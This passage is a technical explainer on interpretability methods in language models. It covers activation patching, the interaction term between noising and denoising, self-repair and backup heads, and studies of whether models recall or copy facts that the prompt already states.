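The labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. If noising keeps 100 edges and denoising keeps only 60, many ADDER edges will appear only in the noising circuit and be labeled AND. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the two circuits about equal in size, which gave acceptable results but relies on an assumption about the model.

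On the name task, almost all of the OR gates in GPT-2 received inputs from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads. Inputs from heads with different functions usually met at AND gates. The experiments therefore show backups within one mechanism, but don't show that two different mechanisms, such as recall and copying, could each produce the answer.

### The interaction term

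Two routes may also overlap only partly, so that removing one loses some of its contribution but not all of it. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact expression for the overlap. It uses the model's score in four runs:

- Y(both) is the score in the clean run.
- Y(route alone) is the score in the corrupted run after we restore the route's clean activations.
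- Y(rest alone) is the score in the clean run after we corrupt the route.
- Y(neither) is the score in the corrupted run.

The effects of noising and denoising the route are then:

noising effect = Y(both) − Y(rest alone)

denoising effect = Y(route alone) − Y(neither)

Both measure what the route adds, but noising measures it while the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt, and denoising measures it while the rest is processing the corrupted one. The difference between them is the interaction effect, INT:

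INT = Y(both) − Y(route alone) − Y(rest alone) + Y(neither)

So the noising effect always equals the denoising effect plus INT. When the rest of the model is working normally, the route matters less if INT is negative, as in an OR gate, and more if INT is positive, as in an AND gate.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that INT is zero if any of these holds:

1. The route's own output is the same on the clean and the corrupted prompt.
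2. Everything that bypasses the route is the same on both prompts.
3. The effects of changing the route and changing the rest simply add up in the score.

For a smooth network, they also show that the size of INT is at most the product of how far the route's output moves between the prompts, how far the rest moves, and the greatest curvature of the later computation over the region between the four runs. Curvature here means how quickly the effect of a small change varies across that region. If the later layers are linear there, INT is zero however far the activations move.

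Because of Condition 2, experiments on agreement prompts can miss redundancy. Suppose we corrupt the Paris prompt by changing only the stated "Paris" to "London", and the recall route doesn't depend on the first sentence. Recall then supplies "Paris" in both runs, so noising and denoising the copying heads will give identical results and INT will be zero, even if the routes are completely redundant. Neither method measures copying without recall, because recall is active in both runs. INT can reveal an overlap between the routes only if the corrupted prompt disables both.

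Real models often have large interaction effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by noising and by denoising, then compared the rankings using a correlation that equals 1 when the order is the same. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, but 0.513 on the task of choosing a later year. On the later-year task, it fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. On the name task, it was as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

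They also tested 129 small programs that researchers had compiled into transformers as benchmarks for circuit-finding methods. In 99 of these, INT was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs. A method can therefore do well on such benchmarks without handling redundant routes.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical model, only recall and copying affect the logit difference between "Paris" and its closest rival. The difference is 0 with neither route, 4 with recall alone and 6 with copying alone. These values don't determine the difference with both routes, so the table compares three possibilities.

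| | Additive | Partly redundant | Fully redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Noising recall | 10 − 6 = 4 | 7 − 6 = 1 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Denoising recall | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Noising copying | 10 − 4 = 6 | 7 − 4 = 3 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Denoising copying | 6 − 0 = 6 | 6 − 0 = 6 | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| INT | 10 − 4 − 6 + 0 = 0 | 7 − 4 − 6 + 0 = −3 | 6 − 4 − 6 + 0 = −4 |
| Removing both | 10 − 0 = 10 | 7 − 0 = 7 | 6 − 0 = 6 |

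Denoising gives 4 for recall and 6 for copying in every column. It measures what each route can do alone, so it can't show how they combine. The noising results change from column to column, but in the fully redundant case noising gives 0 for recall, the same result as for a component that has nothing to do with capitals.

Removing both routes also costs more than the two noising effects would suggest. In the partly redundant case they add up to 1 + 3 = 4, but removing both lowers the score by 7. The missing 3 points are the overlap. With only two routes:

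effect of removing both = noising recall + noising copying − INT

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version for any number of components, which adds a term for every pair and every larger group. Ten components form 1,013 pairs and larger groups, so a researcher who ablates each component separately learns little about the effect of removing all ten together.

The partly redundant case also shows why gates can be a poor fit. Noising recall has an effect of 1, and denoising it has an effect of 4. An experimenter who counts any effect above 0.5 would find recall with both methods and call it an ADDER input. With a threshold of 2, the experimenter would find recall only by denoising and call it an OR input.

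In the fully redundant case, INT is −4, which shows that the two routes' effects aren't additive, but not that both routes were active. Recall and copying might both write to a later component whose output can't exceed 6, so they supply 10 together and the component passes on 6. Or there might be no ceiling, and copying might switch off the recall route whenever the prompt states an answer.

| Run | Ceiling: recall + copying | Ceiling: score | Switch: recall + copying | Switch: score |
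|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 + 6 | 6 | 0 + 6 | 6 |
| Copying removed | 4 + 0 | 4 | 4 + 0 | 4 |
| Recall removed | 0 + 6 | 6 | 0 + 6 | 6 |
| Both removed | 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 |

The two models' scores match in every run. In the model with the ceiling, recall supplied 4 points on the intact prompt, more than enough to put "Paris" first by itself, so the answer was overdetermined. In the model with the switch, copying preempted recall, which supplied nothing. The models differ only in what recall supplied on the intact prompt, which none of the four scores measures.

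Measuring the same four scores more accurately would not distinguish the ceiling from the switch, and neither would intervening in both directions, as Mueller advises. Activating recall in the corrupted run raises the score by 4 in both cases. This shows that recall could have produced "Paris", but we already know that if the model answers correctly without the first sentence.

The partly redundant case is more informative. Corrupting recall in that case lowers the score from 7 to 6 while copying is still in place, so the recall route must have made some difference in the intact run. But it may have supplied 4 points that a later component compressed, or just 1 point because copying had weakened it. It could even have contributed nothing directly to "Paris" and instead helped the copying heads find the right word.

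### Probabilities make additive routes look redundant

All these numbers are logit differences. Many studies report probabilities instead, and the change of scale can create an overlap where the routes simply add up. If "Paris" has one rival and leads it by d, its probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). In the additive case:

| Run | Logit difference | Probability of "Paris" | Loss of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
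| Intact | 10 | 0.99995 | – |
| Recall removed | 6 | 0.99753 | 0.002 |
| Copying removed | 4 | 0.98201 | 0.018 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0.5 | 0.500 |

On this scale, removing either route alone seems to do almost nothing, while removing both halves the probability. INT is about −0.48. The routes look like the inputs of an OR gate, although each adds its full amount to the logits. This happens because the curve is nearly flat once "Paris" is far ahead.

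The KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, has the same weakness. It would be about 0.002 after removing recall, 0.018 after removing copying and 0.69 after removing both. ACDC usually uses this measure, and Chen and colleagues used it to check their gates. Some of the edges they classify as OR may therefore have additive effects on the logits and appear redundant only because the model was already confident.

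The curve is also flat at the bottom, where it has the opposite effect. Suppose a rival answer leads "Paris" by 6 points and each of two components can add 3 points to "Paris". Restoring either one raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.002 to 0.047, but restoring both raises it to 0.5, so the components look like an AND gate even though their effects add.

This may explain part of a result in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. When the researchers restored several neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL together, the peak effect on the answer's probability was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. Joint patching usually gave a peak at least 20% higher with other measures and settings too, so the shape of the probability curve is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that restoring neighbouring layers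 together may stop corrupted information from flowing between them, or that the layers jointly do something none of them can do alone.

The choice of scale also changed where the model seemed to process facts. In the study, MLP layers had 4.33 times as much effect at the last token of the subject's name as at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference.

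Logit differences are better for testing whether the effects of two routes add up, because softmax doesn't flatten them. However, the final normalisation and everything between the routes and the output can still make one route's effect depend on the other, and the result also depends on which rival token the experimenter picks.

### Gradient estimates

Patching every component separately is slow in a large model. Attribution patching is a faster approximation. It measures the slope of the score, that is, how much the score would change after a very small change in each activation. It then multiplies each slope by the full difference between the clean and the corrupted activation:

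estimated effect of noising = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · slope in the clean run

A single backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all components. The estimate is exact if the score changes along a straight line, but it can be far off where the score has levelled out.

In the ceiling model, the two routes together supply 10 points, but the later component caps the score at 6. Slightly reducing either route's contribution would still leave the total above 6, so both slopes are zero and attribution patching gives both recall and copying an effect of 0. For copying, this misses even the effect that ordinary noising would find, which is a 2-point drop in the score.

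Measuring probabilities causes a similar problem in the additive case. At a lead of 10, the slope of the probability curve is about 0.000045. Copying supplies 6 points of that lead, so the estimated loss in probability from removing it is 6 × 0.000045, or about 0.0003. The true loss is 0.018, over sixty times as much.

Chen and colleagues confirmed this on their toy model using edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores connections between components. EAP found neither input of the OR gate because it estimates each connection's effect with all the others in place. ACDC kept one input because it eventually tests that input after removing the other. In GPT-2 small, adding denoising improved completeness most for EAP.

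Measuring the slope in the corrupted run avoids the ceiling. Both routes are at zero in that run, and the later component still responds in full. The estimates are 4 for recall and 6 for copying, which match the denoising effects. But at an AND gate the slope is flat in the corrupted run, so the method misses both inputs. Even perfect estimates would only reproduce the denoising effects, which are the same under the ceiling and the switch.

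### The choice of corrupted prompt

Noising replaces a route's activations with those from another run rather than simply switching the route off, so the result also depends on that run.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* tested only denoising. It found that the peak effect at GPT-2 XL's middle MLP layers was two to five times higher when the subject was corrupted with random noise than when it was replaced with a different subject. The researchers suspect that noise produces internal states the model never encountered in training, which stops later components from working normally.

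Which word the researchers corrupted also mattered. In one task, the model had to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the end. When the researchers corrupted the second "John", patching found at most one of the three. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", nearly every version of the method found all three.

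On the Paris prompt, the corrupted city can make copying look more important than it is. In the additive case, recall adds 4 points to "Paris" and copying adds 6 points to whichever city the first sentence states. We measure the lead of "Paris" over "London".

If we patch the copying heads with activations from a prompt that states "Warsaw", their 6 points go to "Warsaw". "Paris" keeps its 4 points from recall, so its lead over "London" falls by 6 points, from 10 to 4. If we instead use activations from a prompt that states "London", the 6 points go to "London", which moves from 10 points behind "Paris" to 2 points ahead, a change of 12.

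The second patch also changes the model's preference from "Paris" to "London". This doesn't show that the model needed copying to say "Paris", because recall would have been enough if the copying heads had contributed nothing. The patch removed support for "Paris" and added support for "London", and only the removal is evidence of what copying did on the original prompt. The patch with "Warsaw" has a similar problem if we look at the model's actual output, because "Warsaw" would then be 2 points ahead of "Paris".

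The experimenter could remove copying without promoting another city by using a first sentence that states no city. But that changes the text more, and the replaced activations may differ in other ways. The bound of Vaidyanathan and colleagues also allows more interaction when the differences between the two runs are larger.

### Different circuits for the same mechanism

If ACDC keeps only one input of every OR gate, running it again could give a different circuit even though the model hasn't changed. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found this on a large scale for copying. In their task, five random words lead to a target word, ten other words follow, and the first five appear again. The model then has to repeat the target. The words form no meaningful sentence, so there is no fact to recall.

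They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Four sets of prompts each used words from a different frequency range, and a control set mixed the ranges. With three independent samples per condition, this gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from the same frequency range. But circuits tested on another sample from that range were 99.0% to 101.7% as accurate as on the sample used to find them, depending on the model. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to less than 0.5% in the rest. So a circuit can reproduce the behaviour, and removing it can eliminate the behaviour, even though a second run of the same algorithm finds a largely different circuit.

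In the circuits for different frequency ranges, edges that appeared in only one condition improved accuracy on the other conditions almost as much as on their own, even though they too looked specialised. In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions achieved nearly the full circuit's accuracy on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits carry out the same computation through different selections of interchangeable connections.

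They also show how a coarser test can hide this. In the largest model, accuracy was low when they kept only the connections that all five conditions shared. It rose by 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection of the components involved, because this restored many connections that ACDC had discarded.

All these circuits copy, and none of the prompts gave the model a choice between copying and memory. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt after one cue, and to ignore the prompt and give a memorised token after another. In six models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the circuits in those models differed in structure and in what they could do.

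Circuit discovery can therefore separate copying from recall when a cue determines which one the model must use. The Paris prompt has no such cue. If one run of ACDC on that prompt returned only copying heads and another returned only recall heads, both routes could be feeding an OR gate in the model. Either circuit alone would suggest that the model had used just one source.

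## How does a model's own compensation distort the result?

Ablating a component changes the input to every later component, and some of them then add more to the answer's score. This effect, called self-repair, can hide the loss the experimenter was trying to measure.

### Ceilings and self-repair

A ceiling on the score can also hide a loss, without any compensation. In the ceiling model of the Paris prompt, removing recall's 4 points left the score at its limit of 6, although copying's contribution did not change.

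In self-repair, some component changes its output after the ablation. A backup that wrote little starts to write more, or a component that wrote against the answer stops doing so. The table gives an invented example of each, with numbers for the contributions to the lead of "Paris" over its closest rival.

| Run | Recruited backup: copying + recall | Released opposition: copying + recall − suppressor |
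|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 + 0 = 6 | 6 + 4 − 4 = 6 |
| Copying removed | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Recall removed | 6 + 0 = 6 | 6 + 0 − 0 = 6 |
| Both removed | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |

The recruited backup is the switch model described earlier, in which recall is idle until copying is gone. In the other model, a suppressor subtracts any support for "Paris" above 6 points. Both models produce the same totals as the ceiling model.

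Each kind of self-repair makes an active route look less important than it was. When a backup is recruited, removing copying causes a drop of only 2 points, even though copying contributed all 6. Recall can contribute 4 points and still show no drop when it is removed, if there is a suppressor.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair by comparing how much a component directly adds to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the component is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing the head lowers it by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

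### Backup heads in a copying task

Researchers first noticed self-repair in the name task mentioned earlier, indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model preferred the right name ("Mary") to the other one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

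Three "name mover" heads, L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9), L9H6 and L10H0, do most of the final step. Earlier heads detect that "John" appears twice and steer the name movers away from it, so they attend to "Mary" and write it at the last position. To check that these heads copy, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, versus less than 20% for an average head.

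When the researchers replaced the name movers' outputs with averages from sentences about three unrelated people, other heads wrote "Mary" instead. The researchers called eight of these heads "backup name movers". They also found two "negative name movers", L10H7 and L11H10, which lower the score of the name they attend to. They speculate that these two heads stop the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

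IOI tests only copying, because the name "Mary" is in the prompt and the model has no stored fact about who received the drink. The backup heads therefore show that some copying heads can stand in for others, but not that recall can stand in for copying.

### The Hydra effect in factual recall

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in recall too. They tested a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts it could complete correctly, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The prompts did not state the answer, so the model could not copy it.

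*The Hydra Effect* describes experiments that ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output at the last position with its output on other prompts. The experiments measured how much every later layer added to the answer's logit before and after the ablation. In the paper's examples, removing an important attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. The paper names this effect after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

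Late MLP layers also contributed to the repair. In the intact model, they tended to lower the score of the top answer, an effect McGrath and colleagues call "erasure". They lowered it less once an attention layer supporting that answer was removed. Among the middle layers, the Hydra effect and this reduced erasure together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Later layers compensated more when the ablated layer had contributed more. When the researchers ablated attention layer 23 of 32, the layer's original contribution explained 92% of the variation in later layers' compensation. Almost all of that compensation came from MLP layers erasing less, so self-repair at that depth showed little sign of a backup taking over.

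Wang and colleagues suggested that backups might result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still had backups, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

### Partial and noisy repair

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and tested one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from several models, including Pythia-1B, and tested them on ordinary text. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model compensated for the removal, an effect called self-repair, but the compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's score.

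Part of the repair came from the final normalisation, which divides the final vector by s. A head that supports the answer often writes in a similar direction to other components, so removing it makes the final vector shorter. This reduces s, and dividing by a smaller s magnifies the contributions of the remaining components.

Suppose "Paris" leads by 8 points and one head supplies 3 of them. Without the head, the lead should fall to 5. If s also falls from 2 to 1.9, the lead is 5 × 2 / 1.9, or about 5.3. The drop in s restores about 0.3 points even though no other component has changed its output.

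Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. The ablation method also mattered. For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation scale s fell on 91% of the tokens they examined when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. They recommend either holding s fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

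Another part of the compensation came from individual MLP neurons that erase some of a head's contribution. If a head adds 1 point and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the total falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation, but which neurons did so varied by prompt.

Rushing and Nanda also suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that the first one to do it signals to the others that the job is done. On ordinary text, some of the backup name movers do move names. "Backup" may therefore describe what a head does on one kind of prompt rather than a permanent role.

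### Measurements of the name movers in 2026

These early studies showed that self-repair is widespread. More recent work has measured how particular groups of heads depend on each other, and whether compensation starts when the model is damaged or was already present in some form.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues returned to the IOI circuit, using a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names. Restoring L9H9 in the corrupted run raised the right name's lead by 2.575 points, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting it in the clean run, or noising, lowered the lead by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest drop of any head. The interaction effect, which is the difference between the two, was −2.281, so an experimenter who used only noising would greatly underestimate what L9H9 can do.

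Wang and colleagues called eight heads backups, but only four of them resemble name movers. Three of those four, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, with differences of at most 0.02, so they did not behave as backups. L9H0 could not have responded to the name movers, because none of them is in an earlier layer.

Other backups did become more important when the name movers were removed. The effect of L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from lowering the right name's lead by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. The effect of the negative name mover L10H7 also reversed, from lowering the lead by 1.25 to raising it by 0.27.

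The remaining heads don't always help after an ablation. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by 4.75 points, while ablating all 144 of the model's heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raised the lead while the circuit was working but reduced it once the circuit was ablated.

### Conditional co-ablation

Searching for backups by removing every possible group of heads would take too long. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, instead start from a group the researcher already knows about and look for heads that matter more without it. For IOI, the known group was the three name movers, and the method worked as follows:

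1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record the logits.
2. Set one other head to zero and record how much the logits change. Restore it and repeat this for each of the 141 other heads.
3. Set all three name movers to zero and record the new logits.
4. Keep the name movers at zero, set one other head to zero as well, and record how much the logits change from those in step 3. Repeat this for every other head.
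5. For each head, subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4.

The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores about zero, while a backup head scores high.

If we pick one of the eight known backups and one other head at random, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary ablation. But only four of the eight backups were among the method's top eight heads. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads that caused similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depended on which heads they removed and not just on the amount of damage.

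They also compared removing heads together with removing them one at a time. The right name's lead was 2.57 in the intact model.

| Heads removed | Sum of the losses from removing each alone | Loss from removing all together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Name movers and backups | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the backups causes a drop of 0.30 points when the name movers are working and 1.02 points when the name movers have also been removed (1.30 − 0.28). An experimenter who removed only one of the two groups would conclude that it hardly mattered.

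Direct logit attribution shows where the compensation came from:

| Heads | Contribution in the intact run | Contribution without the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The name movers' 2.52 points disappeared, but the model's lead fell only to 2.29. The backups contributed 1.11 points more than before. The other heads had reduced the lead and now increased it, a change of 1.16 points. So slightly more than half of the heads' compensation came from heads not classed as backups.

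To check whether the backups' response mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their outputs from the intact run. This lowered the lead by a further 0.57 points. When they held the normalisation fixed, the backups still kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so normalisation explains only a small part of that increase here.

The evidence beyond IOI is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with the amount of repair each head carried in 12 settings covering name copying and repeated sequences. The correlation was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12.

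### Recruited or already present

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that compensating components were responding to the ablated one all along, and that ablation only changes the strength of the signal they respond to. On this account, the term "backup" is misleading because it suggests a component that switches on when another fails.

They tested this in four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to values between those for a statement and those for its opposite, then measured how much later components supported the correct verdict. If λ is 1 at the original value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value, their proposed rule is:

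contribution = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is the part of the component's contribution that does not depend on the altered neurons, and γ is how strongly the component responds to them. If γ is negative, the component is a "counterweight", meaning its support for the verdict grows as the original signal weakens. If a component switched on only after serious damage, its contribution would stay flat and then rise instead of following a straight line.

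Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the results at three values of λ also predicted the results at values left out of the fit. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

Gong and colleagues found that the backups responded gradually, which fits this picture. When the team weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the size of the backups' outputs rose by almost the same amount each time, to 15% above normal.

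But a steady response doesn't mean that a component supported the answer in the intact run. Suppose "own" is 2 and γ is −2. The component contributes 2 when λ is 0 but 2 − 2 = 0 in the intact run, even though it follows the rule exactly and its response is built into the weights. To find out whether recall contributed to "Paris", we need its contribution at λ = 1, not its slope.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that compensation involves more than one process. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one, the backups responded more strongly, and the heads that suppress copied answers stopped suppressing them. The researchers then left the retrieval heads in place and blocked only their direct input to selected later heads. The suppressing heads again stopped suppressing, but the backups did not respond as they had when the retrieval heads were removed.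 The backups must have been reacting to something beyond that direct input.

### Measuring the intact run

Suppose that on the Paris prompt, removing a model's recall heads has no effect, but removing them after the copying heads have been removed causes a 4-point drop. Conditional co-ablation would give the recall heads a high score. This shows that recall supports "Paris" when copying is missing, but not whether it did so while copying was intact, because the ceiling, the suppressor and the recruited backup would all give this result.

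The most useful check is to measure what the recall heads write in the intact run. In the invented examples, they write 4 points if there is a suppressor and nothing if recall is a recruited backup. Real heads can fall in between, as the eight IOI backups did when they wrote 0.57 points in the intact run, about a third of the 1.68 they wrote after the ablation. If there is a ceiling, the experimenter has to measure what the recall heads supply to the component that levels off, because direct logit attribution would credit that component's output to the component itself.

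Attention is weaker evidence of how much a head contributes. In the intact run, the IOI backup heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads. One of them, L10H6, gave it a weight of 0.29 but added only 0.07 to the lead before the ablation and 0.21 after it. Attention helped to identify heads that could stand in for the name movers, but it didn't show how much those heads were contributing. Similarly, a head that attends to "France" on the Paris prompt may be adding very little to "Paris".

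Even a strong internal signal may not affect the model's output. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup component and an irrelevant one can look identical in the intact run. In their example, both have an activation of 1, and removing either one or changing it slightly has no effect on the logits. A later component does not use the backup's signal while the primary component is working. So if an experimenter finds "Paris" in the vector at "France", the recall route may have retrieved the answer without affecting the output.

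The experimenter can test this by removing copying while freezing the recall heads at their outputs from the intact run, as Gong and colleagues did with the IOI backups. In the ceiling and suppressor cases, the frozen heads still supply 4 points and "Paris" keeps a lead of 4, while in the recruited backup case they supply nothing and the lead falls to 0. The experimenter should also freeze the normalisation so that it doesn't magnify what remains.

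This works only if the frozen outputs come from recall. If a head that reads from the second "France" is passing on the stated "Paris", freezing its output would preserve some of the copying the experimenter meant to remove, and the remaining lead would look like recall.

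## What have experiments found when the context states a fact the model knows?

In most of the experiments described so far, the prompt either gave the model nothing to copy or stated an answer that contradicted its memory. Few researchers have looked inside a model while its prompt stated the same answer it would have recalled. The most direct study concluded that models hardly use recall in this situation, but its main results could also occur if recall contributed as much as ever.

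### Llama-2 and Phi-2 with the answer in the prompt

*Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) studied systems that look up relevant text and add it to the prompt before the model answers. It tested Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) on 1,209 factual prompts collected by Meng and colleagues, such as "Eavan Boland was born in", which the model should complete with "Dublin".

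For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote five passages of about 20 words to serve as context, only one of which contained the answer. If the model being tested already knows the fact, the version with context is an agreement prompt. The researchers then compared the versions with and without context in three ways.

The first was the restoration test of Meng and colleagues, which puts one clean state back into a corrupted run to see how much of the answer's probability recovers. Without context, restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name had a large effect. With context, the effect was about 10 times smaller in Llama-2 and about 35 times smaller in Phi-2. Because Meng and colleagues had linked this position to recall, Ghosh and colleagues interpreted the drop as a sign that the models were relying less on parametric knowledge.

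The second test measured how much information attention heads carried from the subject to the last position, using the size of the vectors they moved. Adding context reduced this amount by a factor of 1.6 in Llama-2 and 7 in Phi-2. With context, the heads carried much more from the stated answer than from the subject.

In the third test, Ghosh and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the subject. They report that this lowered the answer's probability by 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2 without context, but by less than 5% with context. They have also reported much larger drops without context, of about 95% for Llama-2 and nearly 60% for Phi-2. The size of the contrast is therefore uncertain, but the drop was larger without context in both sets of figures.

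They concluded that the models take a "shortcut" by using the stated answer, and rely only minimally on parametric memory.

### Why the effects could be small anyway

The interpretation of the restoration test depends on whether the model could still copy the answer in the corrupted run. Ghosh and colleagues say only that they corrupted "a certain span of the text". Meng and colleagues, whose method they used, corrupted the subject's name. If Ghosh and colleagues did the same, "Dublin" was still intact in one of the passages, and the model could copy it even though "Eavan Boland" was scrambled. The answer's probability would then stay high, so restoring the subject's name could raise it very little.

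A made-up version of the Paris prompt shows how large this effect can be. Suppose recall always adds 4 points to the lead of "Paris" over one other answer, and copying adds either 3 or 4.25 points when the context states the answer.

| | No context | Context, copying adds 3 | Context, copying adds 4.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with recall corrupted | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.986 |
| Probability with recall restored | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.9997 |
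| Effect of restoring recall | 0.482 | 0.047 | 0.014 |
| Compared with no context | – | about 10 times smaller | about 35 times smaller |

Recall contributes 4 points in every column, yet the restoration effect falls by the same factors as in Llama-2 and Phi-2. The example also fits the third test, because when copying contributes 3 points, blocking recall in the intact run lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.953, a loss of less than 5%.

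We chose the numbers to match, so they don't show that recall was at full strength in the real models. A model that had almost stopped recalling would also give small effects. The restoration and blocking tests can't distinguish these cases because copying alone keeps the answer's probability high in both.

The answer's probability in the corrupted run would help readers interpret the tenfold drop in the restoration effect. If that probability stayed close to its clean value, there was little left to restore, so the effect could be small even if recall had not weakened. The drop would be much better evidence of weaker recall if the researchers had also corrupted the stated "Dublin" and the probability had fallen as far as it did without context.

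Another problem with the blocking test is that the passage stating Boland's birthplace also names her. If the researchers blocked attention only to her name in the question, heads at the last position could still get recalled information from her name in the passage.

The second test is more informative because it measures the intact run, where copying can't hide the subject's contribution. In Llama-2, the heads still carried about 63% as much from the subject with context as without it, which is hard to call minimal. In Phi-2, they carried about 14% as much.

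Even these falls may not reflect weaker recall. A head's attention weights add up to 1 across all positions, so adding around 100 words of context usually leaves less attention for the subject. The size of a vector also doesn't show whether it supports "Dublin" or something else about Boland. Running the same test with irrelevant passages of equal length would show how much of the fall came from the longer prompt.

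The prompt also told the models to use the context and not their prior knowledge. Any real fall in recall might therefore be due to this instruction, which the Paris prompt does not contain.

The data support the claim that copying was enough to keep the answer's probability high when attention to the subject was blocked. They also suggest that less information moved from the subject to the last position, especially in Phi-2, but they don't establish that the models made little use of recall.

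### Swapping the stated answer in ATLAS

Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, checked more carefully what the model knew. They studied ATLAS, which consists of a language model and a document-finding system that were trained together. The language model's encoder processes the question and document, and its decoder writes the answer.

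The researchers kept only questions that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without context. This left about 1,250 questions covering 27 relations, such as a country's capital or a person's birthplace. For most tests, they replaced the retrieved document with a single sentence, such as "The capital of Sweden is Stockholm".

The first experiment started from these agreement prompts. The researchers replaced the stated answer with a false one of the same kind, such as "Milan", and measured the change in:

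Y = log(P(Milan) / P(Stockholm))

The change was usually large, and ATLAS tended to follow the context. To find out how it copied, the researchers inserted internal states from the "Milan" run into the "Stockholm" run. Inserting the states from the tokens of the answer given in the context moved the output towards "Milan", while inserting those from other positions had almost no effect.

The MLP layers mattered more than attention, especially in the middle of the network. When the researchers stopped the MLP layers from responding to the inserted states, the stated answer lost much of its influence. They suggest these layers convert the encoder's representation of the answer into a form the decoder can use. So in ATLAS, as in Llama-3-8B, an effect in the MLP layers is not a reliable sign of recall.

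In a second experiment, the context always stated the false answer, and the researchers added noise to either the subject or the words that expressed the relation. The subject and the relation words had a similar influence on whether ATLAS copied the stated answer. The model processed these words mainly in earlier layers, and the stated answer became more important in later layers. Farahani and Johansson infer that ATLAS first determines whether the context is relevant and then copies from it.

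Their examples suggest that the relevance check is fairly crude. When the context stated that Milan became the capital of Sweden in 1634, ATLAS gave "Milan" as the capital of Sweden with a probability of 0.95. When the sentence named Italy instead of Sweden, ATLAS answered "Stockholm" with a probability of 0.64. But it answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.98 when the context stated only that Milan had become well known in Sweden.

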